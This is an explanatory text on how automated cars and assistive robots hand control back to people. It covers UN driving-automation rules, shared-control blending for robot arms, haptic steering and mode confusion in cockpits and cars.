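The 2023 UNECE text of UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to warn the driver immediately if it hasn't detected two signs that the driver is available, such as blinks, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver does nothing for 15 seconds, the car issues a transition demand. Unbuckling the seat belt also triggers one.

Under these limits, a sleeping driver could go unnoticed for a time. If a driver shows both signs and then falls asleep, the car could count the driver as available for another 30 s, give the warning for 15 s and then wait at least 10 s before starting its fallback. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, it would travel about 2 km in those 55 s. The car is still driving itself during that time, so the delay is dangerous only if it meets something it can't handle. Manufacturers can also do more than the regulation requires,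 for instance by treating closed eyes as a sign that the driver is unavailable.

A driver can be available without being attentive. Somebody watching a film counts as available because they blink and move. To count as attentive, the driver has to be looking mainly at the road, checking the mirrors or facing mainly towards the driving task.

During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the automation off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. Grabbing the wheel with one hand while still reading a message therefore doesn't give the driver control, although deliberately turning the wheel can still override the automation.

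The force and duration needed for such a turn depend on how attentive the driver is. Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses the values and must justify them to the body that tests the car. For example, a manufacturer might choose 10 newtons for 0.2 s if the driver is attentive, and 25 newtons for 0.5 s if not.

| Event | Input | Attentive? | Override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knee knocks the wheel | 30 N for 0.1 s | Yes | No, too short |
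| The driver leans on the wheel to reach a dropped phone | 15 N for 0.8 s | No | No, too light |
| The driver steers round debris | 15 N for 0.8 s | Yes | Yes, after 0.2 s |
| A reading driver hears a horn and swerves | 40 N for 0.6 s | No | Yes, after 0.5 s |

The second and third inputs are identical, and only the direction of the driver's gaze shows whether the input was accidental or deliberate. The swerve is harder to classify because the driver clearly means to turn the wheel but hasn't looked at where the car will go. If the car detects that the swerve is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or suppress the input.

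### From the transition demand to a standstill

The regulation treats events that the car knows about in advance differently from surprises. Before a planned event, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway, the car must ask early enough that it could still stop by itself if the driver never answered. If it waits the minimum 10 s and then brakes at 4 m/s², the distance it needs at speed $v$ is

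$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}.$$

This is about 200 m at 60 km/h and 525 m at 130 km/h. For planned events, a map can easily give that much notice.

For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. That may be too late for a relaxed handover. A car travelling at 130 km/h that first detects a closed lane 300 m ahead would reach it in 8.3 s if it kept its speed, before the ten seconds were up. The regulation therefore also requires the car to be able to stop behind a blocked lane without the driver's response, at any speed the system operates at.

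A transition demand that the driver ignores goes through these stages:

1. **At the start**, the car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It keeps driving and may slow down.
2. **By 4 s**, it must escalate the warning and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or short jabs of the brakes. In the lognormal example, about 20% of drivers would not yet have responded.
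3. **After at least 10 s**, it starts the minimum risk manoeuvre. The regulation sets no maximum wait.

In the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds. The car should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, presumably because a stationary car in a fast lane is a serious hazard. The driver can still take over until the car has stopped.

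The regulation also covers the first moments after the driver takes over. The car must not switch automatically to a lesser assistance mode that keeps steering, which might leave the driver unsure who is in control. But it may provide some corrective steering and reduce it gradually, which is sensible if drivers need half a minute to settle, as in the study by Merat and colleagues.

### The rules adopted in June 2026

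The rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 cover more than lane-keeping on motorways, which is all that Regulation No. 157 covers. They come in two parallel versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries with different systems of vehicle approval.

According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, so it could enter into force at the end of January 2027. The global version has no direct effect until countries write it into their own law.

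The rules call a feature that needs a fallback user ADSF-1 and one that doesn't ADSF-2.

| | ADSF-1 | ADSF-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be ready to drive | A fallback user inside the vehicle | Nobody |
| Before handing over | The system checks that the fallback user is ready | A handover is optional |
| If nobody takes over | The system brings the car to a safe, controlled state | The same |

According to *Automated Driving Roles*, a legal glossary, the fallback user must be correctly seated, able to drive and touching the steering control before the system finishes switching off. A remote operator can't be the fallback user. The safe state is called a mitigated risk condition, and Autocrypt says the car must also reach it by itself if no fallback user is available.

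The new rules rely less on fixed numbers than Regulation No. 157 does. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* says they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. UN News reports that the overall standard is to drive at least as well as a competent human. This approach suits a regulation that has to cover both motorway pilot systems and robotaxis, but it leaves each manufacturer to design and justify more of the handover.

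Several governments already want tighter wording. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a set of changes, which GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises. They would require the system to:

- warn through at least two senses and escalate if the user isn't re-engaging
- suspend films and similar activities when the handover starts
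- reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, with permission to increase it again if the car becomes unsafe
- go straight to a mitigated risk condition if an ADSF-1 system has too little time for a handover.

The first two resemble rules that Regulation No. 157 already has, which suggests that the 2026 text leaves them open.

The same group wants better evidence that the user is ready. Instead of contact with the steering wheel, it would require the user to be in a position to operate the controls and to respond appropriately to the handover. This addresses the problem of the quick first input, since a driver can touch the wheel before being ready to drive.

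Another proposed change concerns cars that need no fallback user. The current wording could be misread as requiring the system to start a handover whenever a user asks, so a passenger who wakes up confused and presses the button might be given control. Under the proposed wording, an ADSF-2 system would start a handover only if it determined that the user was available to drive. The UN working group that will consider such changes first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

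### Whether to skip level 3

Some developers think carmakers should skip level 3 and wait until the car needs no driver. The best-known evidence comes from Google, which in 2013 filmed employees in cars that drove themselves on motorways, according to Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). Some napped, put on make-up or used their phones. Google concluded that people in that state could not safely take over when an alert sounded, and dropped the feature.

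In takeover research, drivers respond within a few seconds on average, but they may need more than half a minute to drive steadily, and some may not respond at all. Practice helps, but drivers get less of it as automation improves.

The argument for level 3 is that many people would otherwise use level 2 systems, which may need the driver to take over with no warning. UN Regulation No. 171, as published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, warns that drivers supervise less as such a system improves, and may even mistake it for full automation. A distracted driver at level 3 normally has at least ten seconds to take over, and the car stops itself if they don't, but a level 2 system may provide neither safeguard. The Google tests are therefore also an argument against level 2. They took place years before Regulation No. 157 required cars to check that the driver is available.

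The dispute depends largely on how good the fallback is. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) explains that level 3 assumes a person is ready to take over, while levels 4 and 5 don't. If the driver doesn't respond, a car that can nearly always stop safely by itself makes an unwanted stop on the motorway, but one that can't may crash. A car that can stop itself that reliably is already close to level 4, so the case for level 3 is strongest for cars that hardly need the driver in an emergency.

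Regulation No. 157 comes fairly close to that standard. The car must deal with blocked lanes and many sudden cut-ins alone. The important exception is a severe failure, after which the car may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements and must only aim to make a safe handover possible. Even a successful fallback can leave the car stopped in a live traffic lane. If 0.3% of drivers failed to respond within ten seconds, a million takeover requests would lead to about 2,700 minimum risk manoeuvres, and some would end that way. Simulator studies of takeover time can't show how often other drivers would hit those cars.

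Carmakers introduced Level 3 cars slowly. Honda began leasing 100 of them in Japan in March 2021, and Mercedes-Benz obtained German approval that December for a system limited to 60 km/h. The limit in Regulation No. 157 has since risen to 130 km/h, which more than doubles the distance a car can travel while waiting for the driver to take over. Since March 2025, Switzerland has allowed drivers to use approved motorway systems without constantly watching the road.

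Regulators evidently expect more cars of this kind, since the 2026 UN rules include a class for them. China published a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems on 30 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, and it requires a level 3 car to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the fallback user doesn't take over. That manoeuvre is probably enough to make handover workable in a queue at 60 km/h, where a stop is short and the surrounding traffic is slow. It is less likely to be enough at 130 km/h, because the car travels further before a late response and is a greater danger to traffic behind it if it stops.

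## Combining a person's commands with a robot's

A driver who takes over from an automated car does all of the steering, but some other machines combine their commands with a person's throughout a movement. A typical user of such a machine has limited use of their hands and controls a wheelchair-mounted robot arm with a joystick. The robot's hand can move along three axes and rotate around each of them, but the joystick has only two axes, so the user must keep switching modes to reach for a cup, turn the wrist and close the fingers. In shared autonomy, software infers from the joystick movements that the user is probably reaching for the cup, and helps steer the hand towards it.

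If the user wants the bottle rather than the cup beside it, the robot has to yield control by reducing its share of the movement. It can fail to do this even while visibly responding to the joystick.

### The blending rule

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that several existing kinds of assistance are versions of one rule:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

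Here $u$ is the command the arm carries out, and $\alpha$ is the robot's share of control. At $\alpha = 0$ the person controls the arm directly, and at $\alpha = 1$ the robot works alone.

Suppose the person commands full speed to the right, (1, 0), and the robot commands full speed forward, (0, 1). With $\alpha = 0.2$ the result is (0.8, 0.2), which is 14° away from the person's direction. With $\alpha = 0.6$ it is (0.4, 0.6), which is 56° away, and the arm moves at 72% of full speed because the two commands point in different directions. If the commands were exactly opposite and $\alpha$ were 0.5, the arm would stand still.

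### Inferring the goal

To choose its own command, the robot has to estimate which object the person wants. It starts with a probability for each object and updates it after every command, using Bayes' rule:

$$p(g \mid u_1,\dots,u_t) \propto p(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t} p(u_i \mid x_i, g)$$

Here $g$ is a possible goal, $u_i$ is the person's $i$-th command and $x_i$ is the arm's position at the time. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) assume that people move fairly efficiently, so the probability that somebody with a given goal would give a command falls exponentially with the command's inefficiency in reaching that goal.

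For example, suppose the cup is on the left, the bottle is on the right, and the person is equally likely to want either at first. A push to the left adds no unnecessary cost if they want the cup, but adds 0.5 units if they want the bottle. Each push to the left therefore multiplies the odds that they want the cup by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

The table uses the difference between the two probabilities as the robot's confidence and applies two illustrative rules for setting $\alpha$. The timid rule sets $\alpha$ equal to the confidence, up to a maximum of 0.6. The aggressive rule gives the robot full control once its confidence passes 0.5.

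| Pushes to the left | Probability of the cup | Confidence | $\alpha$, timid | $\alpha$, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 6 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.60 | 1 |

Javdani and colleagues update the probabilities from the person's commands only. If the software also counted the arm's own movement as evidence, every bit of help towards the cup would raise the estimated probability that the person wanted the cup, even without any new input from the person.

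### Timid and aggressive help

*Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) describes an experiment comparing a timid and an aggressive rule. Eight students moved their own arms to control a robot called HERB and had to grasp the farther of two objects. In half of the tasks the robot had the correct target, and in the other half it headed for whichever object was closest, which was the wrong one until the student had clearly reached past it. The robot's confidence rose as the student's arm got closer to the predicted object.

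Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. When the robot was right and the object was hard to reach, every student was faster with aggressive help. When the object was easy to reach, aggressive and timid help took about the same time. When the robot was wrong, timid help was faster.

Timid help was 19.4 seconds faster on average, but the robot's prediction was wrong in half of the tasks, so this average is a poor guide to how a robot that usually predicts correctly would perform. Dragan and colleagues calculate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time. By these two figures, aggressive help saved roughly 9 seconds when the robot was right and added roughly 48 when it was wrong. The 16% applies to eight people and one kind of mistake, so a designer shouldn't treat it as a general limit.

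Students mostly preferred whichever kind of help was faster. When the task was easy and the robot's prediction was correct, though, opinions were split. Some students preferred timid help, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's motion under aggressive help without realising that they weren't in control, a form of mode confusion. Dragan and Srinivasa add in an earlier report on the experiment, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, that students who had seen the robot go wrong didn't trust the aggressive mode afterwards.

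People can also make their goals easier to infer. Dragan and colleagues trained four novices to exaggerate their movements, for instance by swinging wide to the left to indicate the object on the left. On a scale from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right), the average prediction score rose from 0.19 to 0.27. For four other novices, who used a simulated robot with human proportions, it rose from 0.21 to 0.42. The first gain may be too small to improve the robot's help, and many people who need an assistive arm can't make large movements.

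### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that waits until it is confident of the person's goal gives no help at the start, even though it can often help without knowing it. If a cup and a bottle are both half a metre ahead, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, moving forward brings the robot closer to both.

Javdani and colleagues therefore choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all possible goals:

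$$Q(b,a,u) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

Here $b(g)$ is the current probability of goal $g$, and $Q_g$ is the estimated cost of taking action $a$ now and then moving optimally toward $g$. If the cost is the remaining distance, the robot's help points along the average of the directions to the goals, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the unit directions are (−0.20, 0.98) and (0.20, 0.98). When each goal has a probability of 50%, they average to (0, 0.98), so the robot moves almost straight ahead at nearly full strength. Once the hand is exactly between the objects, the two directions cancel and the person has to choose.

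The method also penalises the robot for departing from the person's command. In this simple case, the robot in effect adds its help to the command instead of scaling the command down, as blending does.

Ten people with experience in robotics tried both methods, using two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with the expected-cost method and used significantly less joystick input. Part of the gain may have come about because the study's version of blending measured confidence by distance, so it gave no help at the starting position.

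The participants noticed that they were faster with the new method but still leaned towards blending. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method), their average was 2.9. When asked if they would like to use each method, they rated blending 4.9 out of 7 and the new method 4.1. With ten people, neither difference was statistically significant. One participant got faster with practice but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own".

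The recorded joystick movements help explain the split. Some people who liked the expected-cost method let the robot control most of the movement and made only small corrections. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, even when it was heading for the right object. They wanted it to take a different path, so a better estimate of their goal alone wouldn't have satisfied them.

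### Blending with learned policies

Both methods need a list of possible goals. Newer robots can use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into the robot's next movements. These models can attempt many tasks without a list of goals, but often fail when objects aren't where they were in training.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blended a person's gamepad commands with the output of such a model, without retraining it. They compared three rules, each of which left the robot in full control when the person gave no input:

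- Under the takeover rule, any input above a tiny threshold sets $\alpha$ to 0.
- Under equal blending, any input sets $\alpha$ to 0.5.
- Under the cosine rule, $\alpha = 1/(1+e^{-6\cos\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two commands. The robot's share is close to 1 when they agree and close to 0 when they are opposite.

Fourteen people did two tasks in simulation, and 13 of them did two more with a real arm, such as stacking cups.

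| Method | Success in simulation | Success with a real arm | Workload with a real arm (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | not applicable |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 38.5 |
| Cosine | 75.0% | 67.2% | 41.2 |

With the real arm, all three rules roughly doubled the person's success rate, and people gave input less than half the time. In simulation, equal blending was no better than working alone. Zhou and colleagues think this was because one task required people to keep moving against the robot, and with equal blending a person's input can at most cancel the robot's command.

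The people working alone had only three minutes to practise, watched the real arm through a webcam and failed as soon as they knocked an object over. On three other tasks, an expert in the same room as the arm succeeded every time without help. Shared control could therefore help the novices much more than it would help a skilled operator with a good view.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the system with a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who had a lot of experience with robot arms. With the real arm, sharing control made him 15.5% faster with the same success rate, but he rated the workload at 36.7 to 44.2, compared with 27.5 when he worked alone. In simulation, the takeover and cosine rules lowered his workload, but he still ranked working alone first. He had no training with the shared modes and didn't know which one was active, so he might have come to like them. But several participants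 in the earlier studies also preferred working alone, so an assistive arm should probably let its owner switch the help off.

Generative models can also combine the two commands, though less visibly. *Stiffness Copilot* (2026) describes systems that infer the user's intent and merge their input with expert-like actions. In one such method, partial diffusion, software adds random noise to the person's command and a trained model then removes the noise, moving the command towards something an expert might do. The amount of noise acts as $\alpha$. With no noise, the command goes through unchanged, and adding more noise preserves less of it. If a person wants an unusual movement, the model may keep replacing it with a common one.

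Blending the final commands is cruder than steering the model while it generates its actions, but it worked better in one comparison. On 34 simulated tasks, the cosine rule with an expert user averaged 93% success, compared with 80% and 66% for two steering methods. The expert's ability to correct every mistake as it happened was a considerable advantage, so the result doesn't show that the blending rule itself was better.

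### The condition for a real override

A person can override a shared controller only if some input they can actually produce brings the robot's share to zero. Let $U$ be the set of those inputs. For every position $x$ and every goal estimate $b$, there must be a command such that

$$\alpha(x, b, u_{\text{human}}) = 0 \quad\text{for some } u_{\text{human}} \in U.$$

$U$ depends on the person. For somebody with weak shoulders, $U$ doesn't include a sharp pull on the joystick, so if a rule requires a sharp pull to override the robot, that user can't override it.

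The table shows what happens if the person pushes straight back at full speed while the robot is confident and also commands full speed.

| Rule | Robot's share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | The arm ignores the person |
| Timid, capped at 0.6 | 0.6 | The arm keeps going the robot's way at 20% speed |
| Equal blending | 0.5 | The arm stands still |
| Cosine | 0.002 | The person has control, for practical purposes |
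| Takeover | 0 | The person has control |

A person may still regain control under the first two rules by changing the robot's estimate of the goal, but this takes time. Suppose the user in the cup example has pushed left nine times, so the robot is 99% sure the goal is the cup, and then decides to get the bottle on the right. The robot's share equals its confidence, with no cap.

| Pushes to the right | Probability of the cup | Robot's share | Arm's velocity to the right |
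|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.98 | −0.96 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.91 | −0.81 |
| 6 | 82% | 0.64 | −0.27 |
| 7 | 73% | 0.46 | +0.08 |
| 9 | 50% | 0 | +1.00 |

Each row gives the velocity for a full push to the right at that row's estimate. The arm keeps moving left until the seventh push. If the software reads the joystick ten times a second, seven pushes take 0.7 seconds, which may be acceptable. For a user who can give only one command a second, the arm moves the wrong way for seven seconds.

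The problem is worse if the person wants something that isn't on the robot's list, such as a pen. The probabilities of the listed goals add up to 100%, so the robot can assign the bottle a very high probability just because the cup fits the commands even less well. A designer can reduce this risk by having the robot check whether any listed goal fits the commands well and give the person full control if none does.

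The cosine rule doesn't need goal estimates, but it handles small corrections badly. If the person wants the arm to go 45° to the right of the robot's path, they get only 1.4% of the control. At 90° they get half. Zhou and colleagues warn that the arm can hit an obstacle if the robot steers left around it while the person wants to go right. They note that users can escape by pushing directly backwards, but users have to know to do this, and it is an odd way to ask for a slight turn.

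The takeover rule is the simplest way to meet the condition, and sharing control doesn't always do better. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared a shared controller for a telepresence robot with one that gave the user full control on any input, and found similar outcomes. However, the takeover rule's threshold is so low that a user's tremor is likely to make the robot yield when the user didn't intend it to.

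Overriding the robot is also different from stopping it. Under all three of Zhou and colleagues' rules, a user who lets go of the gamepad gives the robot full control, whereas an arm under direct control would stop. These systems therefore need a separate stop button. Overrides of the gripper are also temporary. After the user opens or closes it on the real arm, the robot has to wait only five seconds before it can reverse the change.

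People adapt to unhelpful assistance, so good results in a user study don't prove that an override works. In Aronson and Short (2024), members of the public still managed to pick up a cup while the robot's assistance pulled towards the wrong goals. This adaptation also makes it harder to infer a person's goal. Someone pushing hard to the right may be compensating for a pull to the left, but software designed as if people ignore the assistance may infer a goal much further right.

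A better test is to have people change their minds. In the user study from *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), people switch goals partway through one scenario and keep hesitating between objects in another.

### Yielding to a push

A worker standing next to a robot arm can command it by pushing it instead of using a joystick. This differs from the scanners described earlier, which are meant to stop the arm before anyone touches it.

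The simplest response is compliance, in which the controller makes the arm behave like a spring. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a steady 10-newton push moves the arm 2 cm from its path, and the arm returns when the person lets go. A lower stiffness lets the same push move the arm further but makes the arm less precise.

Compliance alone may give the person very little control. In *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026), a person slowly pushed on the tool of a robot arm whose controller could resist with at most 20 newtons. While the push held at 20 to 25 newtons, the tool moved 5.4 mm and then stopped, because friction in the joints resisted the rest of the force. About a second after the person let go, the tool was back within 0.1 mm of where it started. This is good behaviour when someone brushes against the robot, but a person trying to move the tool out of the way would have failed.

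A robot needs to tell a deliberate push from an accidental bump. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024), a review, describes systems that stop after an accidental collision and comply with an intentional contact. The two are harder to tell apart when the job itself involves contact, such as polishing. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) models the forces expected from the task and uses a neural network to classify how the measured forces change over time.

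A push can carry more information than "move". Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, built a system that interprets a brief push as one of five commands: move this way, keep a wider safety margin, slow down, stop, or switch to the other target. It works in three steps:

1. The software calculates the torque each joint should need for the planned movement and subtracts it from the measured torque. If the difference stays above a threshold for several readings in a row, the software registers a contact.
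2. It estimates where on the arm the person is pushing, how hard and in which direction.
3. A neural network classifies the push. It uses directions relative to the arm's planned movement, so that it can recognise the same gesture elsewhere on the bench.

The system scored 0.904 out of 1 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the five commands and accounts for both missed and false detections. That is good enough for choosing between two targets but too low for stopping, since a robot that classifies "stop" as "slow down" keeps moving towards the person. A safer design would pause on any unexpected contact and then classify the push, though it would also pause needlessly more often.

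A push can also show that the robot has the wrong objective. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) criticise robots that comply with a push and then return to their original behaviour. If a robot is carrying a full mug too high above the table and a person pushes it down, the robot should infer that the person prefers a lower path and stay low for the rest of the movement. The calculation resembles goal inference, except that the robot updates the weight it gives to height, speed or distance from a laptop.

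Somebody pressing a robot's arm down will usually move it sideways a little too. A robot that treated every part of the push as deliberate would learn a sideways preference that the person doesn't have. Losey and colleagues reduced such unintended learning, and found that learning from pushes improved task performance and satisfaction. A robot may also apply what it learns to later tasks, which makes a mistaken lesson more harmful.

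### Sharing a steering wheel

In haptic shared steering, the driver and the automation both turn the wheel, and the driver feels the automation's force. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid hitting an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2% of cases with haptic shared steering and 21.2% without it.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested haptic shared steering and a takeover rule with 24 people in a driving simulator. Under the takeover rule, a driver's torque above 0.2 newton metres reduced the automation's share to zero. The automation returned gradually after the torque had stayed below that threshold for a second. On a wheel 38 cm across, 0.2 newton metres is a force of about one newton at the rim, a fiftieth of the maximum that UN Regulation No.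 171 allows for overriding a level 2 system. This low threshold makes overriding almost effortless, but on the road a hand resting on the wheel could trigger an override.

On every automated run, the car silently steered into the path of a motorcycle, and the driver had to intervene. Drivers felt less understood by the car the more their torque conflicted with the automation's. They also reported feeling less in control when the wheel resisted them and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they wanted. The participants were mostly young and came from one university, and the researchers treat their findings as preliminary.

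Resistance becomes a safety problem when the driver can't overcome it. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system for teaching racing skills. At its highest level of assistance, the system applies a counter-torque meant to cancel the driver's own, so the driver can't take control however hard they turn the wheel. This may be acceptable in a lesson, where the system later reduces its help until the learner is steering alone, but on a public road the driver couldn't steer around something the car had missed.

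## Showing who is in control

In the experiment with the robot HERB, some students moved along with the arm without realising that it was no longer following them. This is mode confusion, a person's false belief about what a machine is controlling or will do next. A mode is one of the ways in which a machine can behave, such as steering or not steering. The driver of a partly automated car can be wrong in three ways:

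- The driver thinks the automation is on when it is off, or the reverse.
- The driver knows that it is on but is wrong about what it covers, for instance by expecting a system that controls only speed to steer as well.
- The driver knows what the car is doing now but is wrong about what it will do next, for instance after a touch on the brake.

Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, attribute mode problems in aircraft, military and medical systems to much the same difficulties. They add that a complex machine's status is a list of the modes of all its parts. A car with two functions that can each be on or off has four possible states, and a car with five has 32, so a single "on" light can't show which state the car is in.

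The direction of the error also matters, because if the driver wrongly thinks the car is steering, nobody is. If the driver makes the opposite mistake, both are steering, and the driver may at least feel the wheel resist.

### Origins in aircraft cockpits

Early research on mode errors dealt with simple devices such as text editors, in which one key can do different things in different modes. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found a harder version of the problem in airliners. An autopilot can change modes without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, so the pilot has to keep track of these changes too.

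Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long scenario in a Boeing 737 simulator and asked them questions along the way, including how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. One pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Some said afterwards that they would have held the levers back by hand, so the answers show gaps in knowledge more clearly than they show what the pilots would have done.

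The crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990 shows how a mode change can go unnoticed. Sarter and Woods describe the sequence as follows:

1. During the approach, the pilot selected a lower altitude.
2. The aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. In that band, choosing a lower altitude also switched the autopilot to a mode called open descent.
3. In open descent, the engines went to idle and the autopilot ignored the programmed altitude limits. To keep up the selected speed without engine power, it descended steeply.
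4. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with idling engines.

The pilot made the selection deliberately, but it also changed the mode because the aircraft was inside the 200-foot band. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know this, and so had no reason to check the display for a new mode.

Displays can cause similar errors. In one airliner, pilots used the same display to enter a rate or an angle of descent. An entry for 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one for 2.5 degrees, and only a separate mode indication showed which the autopilot would follow.

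### When a car gives back half the task

Cars add the problem of partial disengagement, in which the driver takes back one function and the car keeps another. The table shows a hypothetical level 2 car that follows UN Regulation No. 171 and is controlling both speed and steering when the driver acts.

| Driver's action | Who controls speed afterwards | Who steers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the wheel | Car | Driver, at least for the moment |
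| Presses the accelerator | Driver, then the car again | Car |
| Brakes harder than the car | Driver | Depends on the design |
| Switches the system off | Driver | Driver |

After a driver brakes, it can be unclear whether the car is still steering itself. The regulation requires braking to end automated speed control but has no matching rule for steering. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, checked the owner's manuals of nine brands. Braking ended automated speed control in all nine, but automated steering in only some.

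On a straight road, a driver who has just braked may not be able to feel the difference, because the car stays in its lane for a while either way. The next bend reveals it. If a car travels straight ahead at speed $v$ into a bend of radius $R$, then after $t$ seconds it has drifted sideways by about

$$y = \frac{(vt)^2}{2R}.$$

A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. If it goes straight at 100 km/h where the road bends with a radius of 500 m, it crosses the line in about one second. Average takeover times in experiments are much longer, so a driver who has let go of the wheel would probably react too late.

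Under UNECE's definitions, a system that is "on" can be either active or in stand-by, and in stand-by it does no steering or braking. The car must therefore show which state the system is in. The manufacturer must also prevent rapid switching between the two states, which drivers could not follow.

### What drivers expect

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 838 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, about who would mainly control the car after each kind of intervention. The table shows the percentage who answered "the driver".

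| Intervention | Speed, level 2 | Steering, level 2 | Speed, level 3 | Steering, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 87.4% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 51.9% |
| Turning the wheel | 46.1% | 93.9% | 43.4% | 85.4% |
| Accelerating | 86.4% | 44.4% | 82.3% | 40.8% |

Nearly half of respondents expected that turning the wheel of a level 2 car would give them control of the speed, but none of the nine brands worked that way. For level 3, respondents were almost evenly split over who would be steering after they braked, so about half would be wrong whichever design a manufacturer chose. They also seemed sure of their answers, since fewer than 3% on average chose "I don't know".

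The survey measured what respondents expected rather than whether they were confused while driving. Only 229 respondents had used both lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance. Some lane-keeping systems only nudge the steering wheel, so "the driver" can be a correct answer even while the system is on.

Many owners don't know what their own car can do. *Do I have it?* surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars that came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these, 17.1% wrongly believed their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% that it had no lane keeping. An owner who doesn't know the car has lane keeping could mistake a steering correction for a fault.

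### Measuring confusion on the road

In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) had 16 people drive a modified Volvo for about 45 minutes on a highway near Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, level 2 and a simulated level 3, in which a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car. The researchers filmed the participants, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards.

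| Observation | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 (the paper gives both) |
| Took their hands off the wheel in level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

Only the last row comes directly from what drivers said they believed. All three cases followed the driver's first takeover request. Two of these drivers had expected the car to return to level 2, which they had been using before, but it had switched to manual.

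The other rows are harder to interpret. Five of the 16 drivers (31%) took their hands off the wheel in level 2, but they weren't necessarily all confused. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered beside the wheel, apparently to test whether the car would steer. Drivers who kept their hands on the wheel in level 3 may just have been cautious.

In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025) describe a driver who answers a text message in a level 2 car. The driver may believe the car is in a higher mode, or may know the mode and text anyway. A confused driver can also do the right thing by luck.

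Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drivers are confused, and that 60% of the confused drivers and 10% of the others take their hands off the wheel. A researcher who counted every driver with their hands off the wheel as confused would count 150 drivers, 90 of them wrongly, and would miss the 40 confused drivers who kept their hands on the wheel.

A direct measure of mode confusion compares what the driver believes with what the car is doing. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, this comparison happened by chance when the experimenter asked a Tesla driver to turn Autopilot back on and the driver replied, "I thought it was on." Eight groups in the study (44%), including this driver's, discussed problems with the car's design, but that figure isn't a rate of mode confusion.

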